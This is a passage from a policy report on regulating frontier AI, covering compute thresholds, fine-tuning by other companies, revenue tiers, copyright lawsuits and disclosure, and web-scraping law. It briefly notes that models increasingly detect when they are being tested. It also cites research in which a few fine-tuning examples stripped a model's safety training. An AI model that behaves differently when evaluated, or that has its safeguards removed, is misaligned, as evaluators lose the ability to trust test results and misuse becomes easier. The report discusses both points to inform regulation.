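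These rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, so small developers may have gained less than average. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it lets small developers train their models on the outputs of large developers' models.

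Improvements in efficiency also help the largest developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that whoever has the most compute usually reaches a new capability first, and others follow as the cost falls. A threshold that covers only the leaders does not restrict the developers who follow, but it can reveal a danger a year or two before it spreads. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example.

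Developers keep training larger models, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They expected a threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to capture only about 14 to 16 models a year.

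Whether to raise or lower the thresholds depends on what the rule is for. If legislators want to examine new capabilities, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. If they are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models with that ability become cheaper to build. The EU mostly follows the first approach, since its legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones. The American definition of catastrophic risk describes fixed amounts of harm, which fits the second approach better.

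### Who may move it

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, this official must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a threshold, but lowering it would take a new act of Congress. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Lau and colleagues list changes to the bill, but none concerns the thresholds. Letting the Under Secretary lower them too would be a small amendment, and it would matter more to the law's reach in 2030 than any choice of starting figure.

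In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. South Korea's figure is in a decree that the government can amend without a vote in parliament.

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers given by the main law. It has been slow to do so. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, but work on the other criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models might soon cross the threshold, but the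 Commission had not committed to a change. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July gave companies more time to meet other duties but did not suspend those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Companies do have a reasonable interest in a stable threshold, because they plan training runs long in advance.

### When another company modifies the model

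Most companies that work with general-purpose models start from someone else's. The European Commission treats such a company as a provider, with a provider's responsibilities, once its modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, the equivalent of further training on 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others.

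The rule applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. Any change the original developer makes to its model after the large pretraining run starts counts as part of the same model, so the developer cannot escape its duties by calling an update a new product. A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and data. However, if the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also meet the additional duties for such models.

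The Commission set the limit as a fraction because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed number, a small change to a large model would have counted the same as a thorough change to a small one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high limit is meant to leave out most modifications. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

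A threshold set as a fraction of the original training compute is sensible for paperwork about training data, but it misses the modification that matters most for catastrophic risk. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Even training Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million more tokens would take only about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than one part in 100,000 of the original training. Any fraction low enough to catch this would also cover ordinary businesses. Either the original developer has to consider the removal of safeguards before releasing the weights, or the law has to forbid it regardless of the compute used.

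### Tests of revenue and spending

Revenue is simple to check and shows roughly whether a company can afford compliance staff and auditors. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a company can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the federal draft of June 2026 placed its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The draft would therefore have imposed almost no duties on such a laboratory.

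The FRONTIER Act replaces that test with three tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Every tier requires a model above 10^26 operations, whether finished or still in training. Developers in all three tiers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, and those in the upper two have further duties, including safety frameworks and audits. Under the bill, a company's figures are combined with those of its affiliates and checked on the first day of each month. Spending counts however the company's accountants classify it. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, said that "not every AI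 developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The tiers only partly solve the problem of the laboratory without revenue. Suppose one raises $15 billion, spends $12 billion over three years and trains a model with 10^27 operations, but sells nothing. It spends enough for the top tier but stays in the lowest, because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. The revenue condition is hard to justify here, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. Dropping that condition and keeping the spending test would move the laboratory to the top tier.

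Under a spending test, outsiders cannot check the figure as easily as they can check revenue in a public company's accounts. The test is also more likely to cover a wasteful developer than an efficient one with an equally capable model. And a laboratory that gets free chips from a friendly government may record little spending.

### Regulating the company as a whole

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would focus regulation mainly on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest that a law could apply to developers whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes some large amount. The law would cover how the company conducts itself, including its security, its internal use of models and its decisions about risk. Regulators would not need to establish which of its models passed a threshold.

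This approach deals well with the GPT-5 problem, because a company would remain covered even if it shifted its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning or split a product among several models. It also suits dangers that arise inside a company before release, like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the important facts included how OpenAI ran its tests. It does not cover a university that trains one large model.

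The main objection is that a company too small to be covered can still create danger. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in two years, a developer with a modest budget can match what the largest companies had two years earlier, and it can publish the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach fits risks that appear first at the largest companies, such as the automation of AI research, but it is less suited to the misuse of models that others can later build cheaply. The American laws already combine the two approaches, since they use compute to identify frontier developers and then impose many duties on the company. They would be better if the safety framework also applied to every model that a covered developer considers among its most capable, regardless of training compute.

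### Capability tests and designation

A law could also apply to models that can do dangerous things, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon or break into protected networks on their own. This criterion comes closest to what legislators care about, and no change in training methods would make it obsolete. But nobody can tell whether the law covers a model until it has been built and tested, which is too late for duties that apply during training. A developer that doesn't want to be covered also has a reason to test half-heartedly. There are no agreed methods for measuring several of these abilities, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If this were the only criterion, every small developer would also have to run the tests to prove that it was exempt.

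Capability tests work better as the second step in Heim and Koessler's scheme, after compute has been used to pick out the models worth testing. The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption is similar. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced.

The EU relies on designation to cover dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission may designate a model as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the AI Act include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, which may ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission could designate a distilled or sparse model with exceptional abilities,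 or a small model that a great many businesses depend on.

Companies cannot predict designation as easily as a numerical threshold, and they will lobby or sue to avoid it. The regulator must also know that the model exists and employ people able to judge it, so designation will probably come after release, when it may be pointless because the weights have already been published. These are reasons to use designation sparingly, as an addition to a threshold. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent power, so if a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and its own staff found that the model could design a pathogen, no federal official could bring it under the act.

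## Copyright duties on training data

Copyright duties apply to many more developers than the rules on catastrophic risk do. In the EU they cover every provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of the model's capability and even if the provider gives its weights away. They are meant to let authors find out whether a developer has used their work, and then refuse or ask for payment. Older copyright law determines whether the developer needs permission at all, and courts in the United States and Europe are applying that law to AI case by case.

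### What copyright controls

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it and make it available to the public, subject to exceptions. It protects the author's expression, such as the sentences of a news article, but not the facts the article reports. To train a model, staff download works to the company's servers, and software makes more copies when it cleans and prepares the text. The works may come from a bookshop, a licensed archive, the open web or a pirate site, and a court that permits the training may still find that downloading pirated copies infringed copyright.

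The finished model may also reproduce parts of the works. A passage that appears thousands of times in the training data can become predictable enough for the model to repeat it word for word. Researchers measure this by giving the model the start of a passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token that actually follows. To reproduce 50 tokens word for word half the time, it must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986^50 ≈ 0.5. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached this level for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The model had memorised far less of most other books tested.

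### What authors and developers want

Authors and publishers want payment, consent and credit. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) calls for voluntary, negotiated licences. It argues that AI services use newspapers' reporting to answer questions, which removes readers' reason to visit the newspapers that paid for it. Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that some publishers have already lost traffic to AI summaries.

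Developers reply that a model learns patterns from its training data, that nobody owns patterns or facts, and that no company could negotiate with the owners of every page on the web. If the law required such negotiation, only the richest developers could train a model, and the public would lose some of the benefit of accessible knowledge. Curry reports in *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini* that the US Justice Department also argued in September 2026 that limits on training could help foreign rivals. The developers' case is strong for millions of old forum posts whose writers nobody could find, but weaker for a newspaper archive with one owner who is ready to sell a licence.

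### The American cases

American developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A defendant has a better chance if the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the material a new purpose.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, but it had also downloaded and kept millions from two pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use and that keeping the pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026),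 the settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before fees and any division between author and publisher.

US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. Anthropic could therefore have owed between $360 million and $72 billion for those books at trial. The settlement does not cover the model's output or any book missing from the list. It also did not set a price for training, because under Alsup's ruling a company that buys one copy of each book can train on them without paying the authors anything more.

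Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the Llama models. He found for Meta on training because the authors had no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would harm the market for their books. However, he warned that competition from large numbers of AI-written works could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes. The case is still active, and the authors now claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted works to other people through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

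*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* produced the first decision by a federal appeals court. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, but could not get a licence. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos using Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes in dispute were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training* puts the number of disputed headnotes at 2,243. ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and could have trained on the court opinions, which are free. The case now goes back to a Delaware court for trial on damages and the remaining issues, although ROSS has closed.

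The ruling does not settle whether training chatbots on copyrighted text is fair use. ROSS's software only found existing passages in court opinions, and the judges explicitly distinguished it from models that write new text, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

The courts also disagree about lost licence fees. The Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such losses. Chhabria explained that the argument is circular, because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the rulings. A licensing market may decide the case if the court finds that the training was not transformative, but may not matter otherwise. Publishers who sign licences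 with AI companies are therefore also creating evidence of a market that could be used in future lawsuits.

*New York Times v. OpenAI* could bring the first ruling on a chatbot that reproduces its training data. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 output that closely matched its articles. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no comparable evidence. A federal court in Manhattan has combined the suit with others, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an automated news summary, found no decision by 5 November.

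### The European cases

EU law has no general fair use defence. Instead, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Courts now have to decide how much of the process of building a model this exception covers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT repeated the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics. It found that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect those copies, because the exception allows copying for analysis and the weights stored the lyrics themselves. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. The decision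 was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of an image model in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering its model there. The judge rejected this because the weights did not store Getty's photographs, but she later allowed Getty to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. Getty also won a small part of its trade mark claim over images that carried its watermark.

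Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data matters most to developers that publish their weights. If the weights contain copies of songs, everyone who downloads the model in Germany makes another copy, and a songwriter could try to stop its distribution. If the weights contain no copies, a developer can train in a country with permissive law and offer the model anywhere.

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs websites in Hungary, claims that Google trained its Gemini chatbot on its articles and copied them in answers to users. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he still thought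 that the text and data mining exception generally covers training if the developer meets its conditions.

Szpunar's main advice concerns articles that a chatbot fetches while answering a question. The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* explains that, in his view, the company may infringe if its chatbot gets around a paywall or reuses so much of an article's wording that the user no longer needs to read the original. He doubted that Like Company's own example reused that much. The court usually follows its advisers and should rule within months.

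### The duties in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, copyright law still determines when a developer needs permission to use training data. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish information that rightsholders can use.

Providers must adopt a copyright policy that includes a way to find and respect opt-outs. A recital in the Act extends this duty to models trained outside the EU, so that developers gain nothing by training elsewhere, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted. The Code of Practice is voluntary (Clifford Chance, *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers*, 2025), but developers that sign it also promise to avoid known piracy sites when collecting data, reduce the risk of infringing output and name a contact for complaints.

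Once an owner has opted out, a developer needs a licence to mine the work. An opt-out for material on the web should be readable by software, and the Code's signatories have agreed to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy from a website. The website's operator controls this file, so a photographer cannot use it to protect pictures on other people's sites. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a registry that would hold a digital fingerprint of each reserved work so that software could recognise the work wherever it appeared. The Commission is still finishing a feasibility study.

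The second duty is to publish a summary of the training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has them:

- choose one of three broad size bands for each type of content, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text;
- name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type;
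- state whether they have licensed any data, without naming the sellers;
- name their crawlers and the period of collection;
- list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken.

Smaller companies may list 5% of domains, or 1,000 if that is fewer. Providers must publish the summary for a new model by the time it reaches the EU market, but have until August 2027 for older models. The Commission can fine non-compliant providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

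Most developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The companies must explain how they follow EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. The Commission can fine companies that give misleading answers or do not answer.

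The pressure seems to have had some effect. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the January study's authors work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and MiniMax was the only Chinese provider. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, though part of the increase comes from newly released models. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need one.

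### Where compliance fails

Even with a complete summary, a novelist could not tell whether a model was trained on her book. The template does not require developers to list individual works, and the AI Office does not check whether a developer used a particular one. If a developer scraped two million domains, it would list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. The novelist's website would almost certainly be too small to appear. A large document-sharing site might be on the list, but she would not know whether the developer had taken her book from it. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about domains missing from the list, but they may refuse.

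In practice the largest developers publish even less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship model, gives these answers:

| What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets, with links | Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no version or link |
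| Whether it licensed datasets from rightsholders | "Other", with a note that its partnerships may include access to archives |
| Crawler and period of collection | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Names of the top 10% of domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but no names |

The missing domain names matter most, because a publisher could have checked them for its own site. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider, OpenAI included, had named the sites it crawled. On the lab's scale from A+ to F, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have so far scored C+ or lower for transparency. These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law. But the French developer Pleias earned an A+, so the template allows a useful answer.

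The lack of detail also affects lawsuits. The European Publishers Council objects that Like Company, which sued Google, could hardly prove that Google had trained on its articles when only Google knew what it had used. The other half of the case concerns articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. The summary would not have helped there either, because the mandatory parts of the template exclude such articles.

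Opt-outs often come too late to prevent copying. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so no website could block that crawler by name during the first ten years of the collection period in OpenAI's summary. OpenAI says it also checks public datasets for opt-outs where the information is available, which may remove some older pages. But a developer need not delete what it lawfully copied before an opt-out, because the 2019 directive allows it to keep copies for as long as text and data mining requires.

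Deleting the copies would not change a model that has already learned from them. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but did not require changes to its models. A developer can add a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a song, but the reliable way to remove the song's influence is to retrain the model without it. At the prices used earlier, retraining a model at the American threshold would cost about $140 million. Even then, some influence might survive if the new training data includes text written by older models that learned from the song. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for Astra.

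### Proposals for disclosure, licensing and levies

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contain copyrighted material and whether the company bought or licensed them. As with the EU template, they need not list individual works. The act sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general law against unfair competition. xAI sued to overturn the act in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the act while the case proceeds.

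The federal draft of June 2026 would have displaced AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act probably would not displace it, because the act's preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk and AB 2013 concerns the contents of datasets.

Two bills in Congress would go further than California. The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require developers to tell the US Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had used before they could release a model. The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would let an author who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work get a subpoena for the training records. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The subpoena would help the novelist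 more than any published summary, because she could ask about her own book. The developer would also not have to reveal its whole collection to competitors. Both bills will lapse with the present Congress unless it passes them. French senators proposed a related rule in December 2025, under which a court would presume that a developer had used a work if there was some sign that it had.

In late 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that rights holders could opt out of, much like the EU's. After strong opposition from musicians and writers, it said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred this option, but it did not choose another. The European Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive and will explore measures to make licensing easier, in response to a March 2026 resolution in which the European Parliament called the present rules insufficient.

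Licensing training data work by work is expensive. A typical book has about 130,000 tokens, so 10 trillion tokens equals about 77 million books. At $3,000 each, the rate in the Anthropic settlement, those books would cost about $230 billion. Ordinary licences would be much cheaper than a settlement for piracy, but the developer would still have to find and pay millions of owners.

In December 2025, a committee of the Indian government proposed letting developers train on any work to which they had lawful access, in return for a share of their revenue. A central body would distribute the money to rightsholders. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) that AI companies pay a levy on the output of their systems. Collecting societies would use the money to support human authors.

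Neither scheme requires an author to prove that a developer used her work, so gaps in the training summaries would not stop authors from being paid. But the payments might be small. A levy of 1% on $20 billion of revenue would raise $200 million, or $20 each for ten million authors. The Indian proposal also has no opt-out, so it would suit authors who mainly want to be paid but leave those who object to AI training on principle worse off than under the EU's rules.

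## Limits on scraping the web

A European author can refuse text and data mining under copyright law, but the refusal has to reach the crawler, the program that does the copying. A crawler starts with a list of web addresses, saves a copy of each page, and adds the links it finds to the list. With each request it sends a name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The operator chooses the name and can send a false one.

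### What can keep a crawler out

Before it opens any other page, a well-behaved crawler downloads the site's robots.txt file. A newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

GPTBot may then not open any page, while crawlers that the file doesn't name, including any launched later under a new name, may open everything outside the subscribers' folder. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted it in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and advise sites that need protection to use real security measures.

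| Layer | How it works | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site lists which crawlers may open which folders | The operator's goodwill, unless a law or contract adds a duty |
| Terms of service | Visitors agree not to scrape | A suit for breach of contract |
| Login | The server sends the page only to account holders | The password, contract law and computer-access law |
| Technical block | The server turns away known crawlers or sets a puzzle (CAPTCHA) | The block itself and anti-circumvention law |
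| Paid crawling | The server answers with a price | A technical block until the crawler pays |
| Privacy law | Limits the collection of personal data, even from public pages | Regulators' fines and orders to delete |

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began testing paid crawling in July 2025. Its server answers a crawler with the code for "payment required" and a price, then delivers the page if the crawler agrees to pay. A crawler that passes as a human reader gets the page for free, so the system depends on Cloudflare's ability to spot bots.

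### One page's path into a training set

Even if a regional newspaper uses robots.txt to disallow every AI crawler its staff have heard of, and those crawlers comply, its articles can still end up in a training set.

A developer whose crawler is refused by a newspaper may still get the newspaper's articles from the Common Crawl archive, which goes back to 2008. Common Crawl's own crawler obeys robots.txt, but the newspaper has to refuse that crawler too, and a new rule does not remove copies made in earlier years. A developer that downloads the archive never visits the newspaper's server, so nothing the newspaper installs there can stop the download. Copyright and privacy law still apply to the copy.

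The newspaper also wants readers from search engines, so it admits their crawlers. It can stay in Google Search but use a separate name, Google-Extended, to refuse to let Google train Gemini models on its articles. But Google's results pages show excerpts, and other companies scrape those pages. Google's defences against bots matter more there than the newspaper's. Reddit claims that Perplexity, an AI search company, got Reddit posts this way after Reddit had refused its crawler, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*.

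A search company may also sell what it collects. News Corp accused Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of scraping Wall Street Journal and New York Post articles and selling them for AI training. CNA's *News Corp, Brave end US copyright dispute over news article scraping* reports that the two companies asked a court on 2 December 2026 to dismiss the case permanently. The court will therefore not rule on the practice.

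A chatbot may also fetch an article when a user asks for a summary of it. Perplexity says its fetcher for such requests generally ignores robots.txt because a person asked for the page. A login or a technical block can still stop the fetcher if the server recognises it. Otherwise, the article becomes part of a conversation that the developer may later train on, depending on its terms and the user's settings.

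Finally, someone may paste the article into a forum. The forum's robots.txt and terms govern that copy, and the forum may already have sold access to its posts, as Reddit has done with Google and OpenAI. The newspaper can only ask the forum to take the post down.

### A shared signal for AI training

Robots.txt rules apply to crawlers by name, so a publisher that accepts search but refuses training has to keep track of every company's bots. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to let sites state their preferences by purpose instead. The group called for final comments that September, and IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the response was not what the chairs had expected. The chairs moved the target date from August 2025 to August 2026.

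*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. It treats search as a separate use, which must link to the original and may not include summaries. The draft still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. Anyone who receives a preference is free to ignore it.

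On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler scheme. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes that sites write ordinary robots.txt rules under an invented crawler name, `__usage_ai-training`. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reports that Anthropic is already introducing the scheme, OpenAI promises it within months and Google aims for 2027.

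Publishers could easily misunderstand the new signal. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that a rule addressed to all crawlers does not count, so a site that has refused every bot for years has stated no preference about training. The signal also doesn't stop crawlers from downloading content. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told Digiday that the companies were using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, criticises coverage that ignored the unfinished standards process. They have a point about procedure, but publishers would still gain from a single rule that four of the largest companies honour. The bigger weakness is that other developers can disregard it.

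Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to obey robots.txt, including when other companies run crawlers for them. They also promise not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and to respect other suitable machine-readable signals, which could eventually include the IETF's. These promises do not cover old copies in Common Crawl, though the AI Act's copyright duty still applies to their use. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

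### Contract and computer-access claims

For years the leading American case was *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, an analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In 2022 a federal appeals court in California held that hiQ's scraping probably did not break this law, because anyone could open the pages. Scrapers often cite that ruling, but hiQ eventually lost the case. A lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping.

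Contract claims against scrapers can also fail. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a judge held in 2024 that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Federal copyright law may also displace a site's state-law claims, including those for breach of contract, if they amount to complaints about copying.

Reddit avoided the second problem, at least for now, in its suit against Anthropic. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times to collect training data, against its user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent all five claims back to a California state court (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The claims concern how Anthropic accessed the site, what it told Reddit and what Reddit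 had promised its users. Thompson wrote that the agreement binds Anthropic, but she relied on Reddit's allegations, which no court has tested. If Reddit proves them, fair use won't help Anthropic much, since it is a defence to copyright claims.

Two other suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Both concern SerpApi, a company that sells Google search results it collects by getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots off its results pages.

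In Google's own suit against SerpApi, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results in July 2026, because links and facts are not copyrighted works. On 9 November she dismissed the rest, which concerned material that Google licenses from others, but gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint or lose the case permanently. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she accepted that disguised browsers and automated CAPTCHA-solving count as circumvention. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) notes that she has not declared the scraping lawful.

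Reddit did better in New York, where on 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of its case against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. SerpApi (2026) argues in a press release that it only ever visited Google's pages and that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts. Engelmayer rejected the idea that a lock must keep everyone out. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) quotes his comparison with a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for its residents. But he dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because they amounted to complaints about copying.

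The two judges also disagree about Reddit's licence with Google. Engelmayer found it plausible that the licence authorised SearchGuard, whereas Gonzalez Rogers found that Google's account of the licence did not show that the posts' owners had authorised it. An appeals court may have to settle the point. The law sets minimum damages of $200 for each circumvention. SerpApi calculates that it would owe $7.06 trillion on Google's figures, which implies about 35 billion violations. No court would expect SerpApi to pay that much, but a tiny fraction of it would put the company out of business.

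Courts are also hearing cases about AI assistants that visit websites for users. On 1 December 2026, a California judge narrowed Amazon's suit over Perplexity's assistant but let the claims about its use on iPhones and iPads continue, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

### What privacy regulators allow

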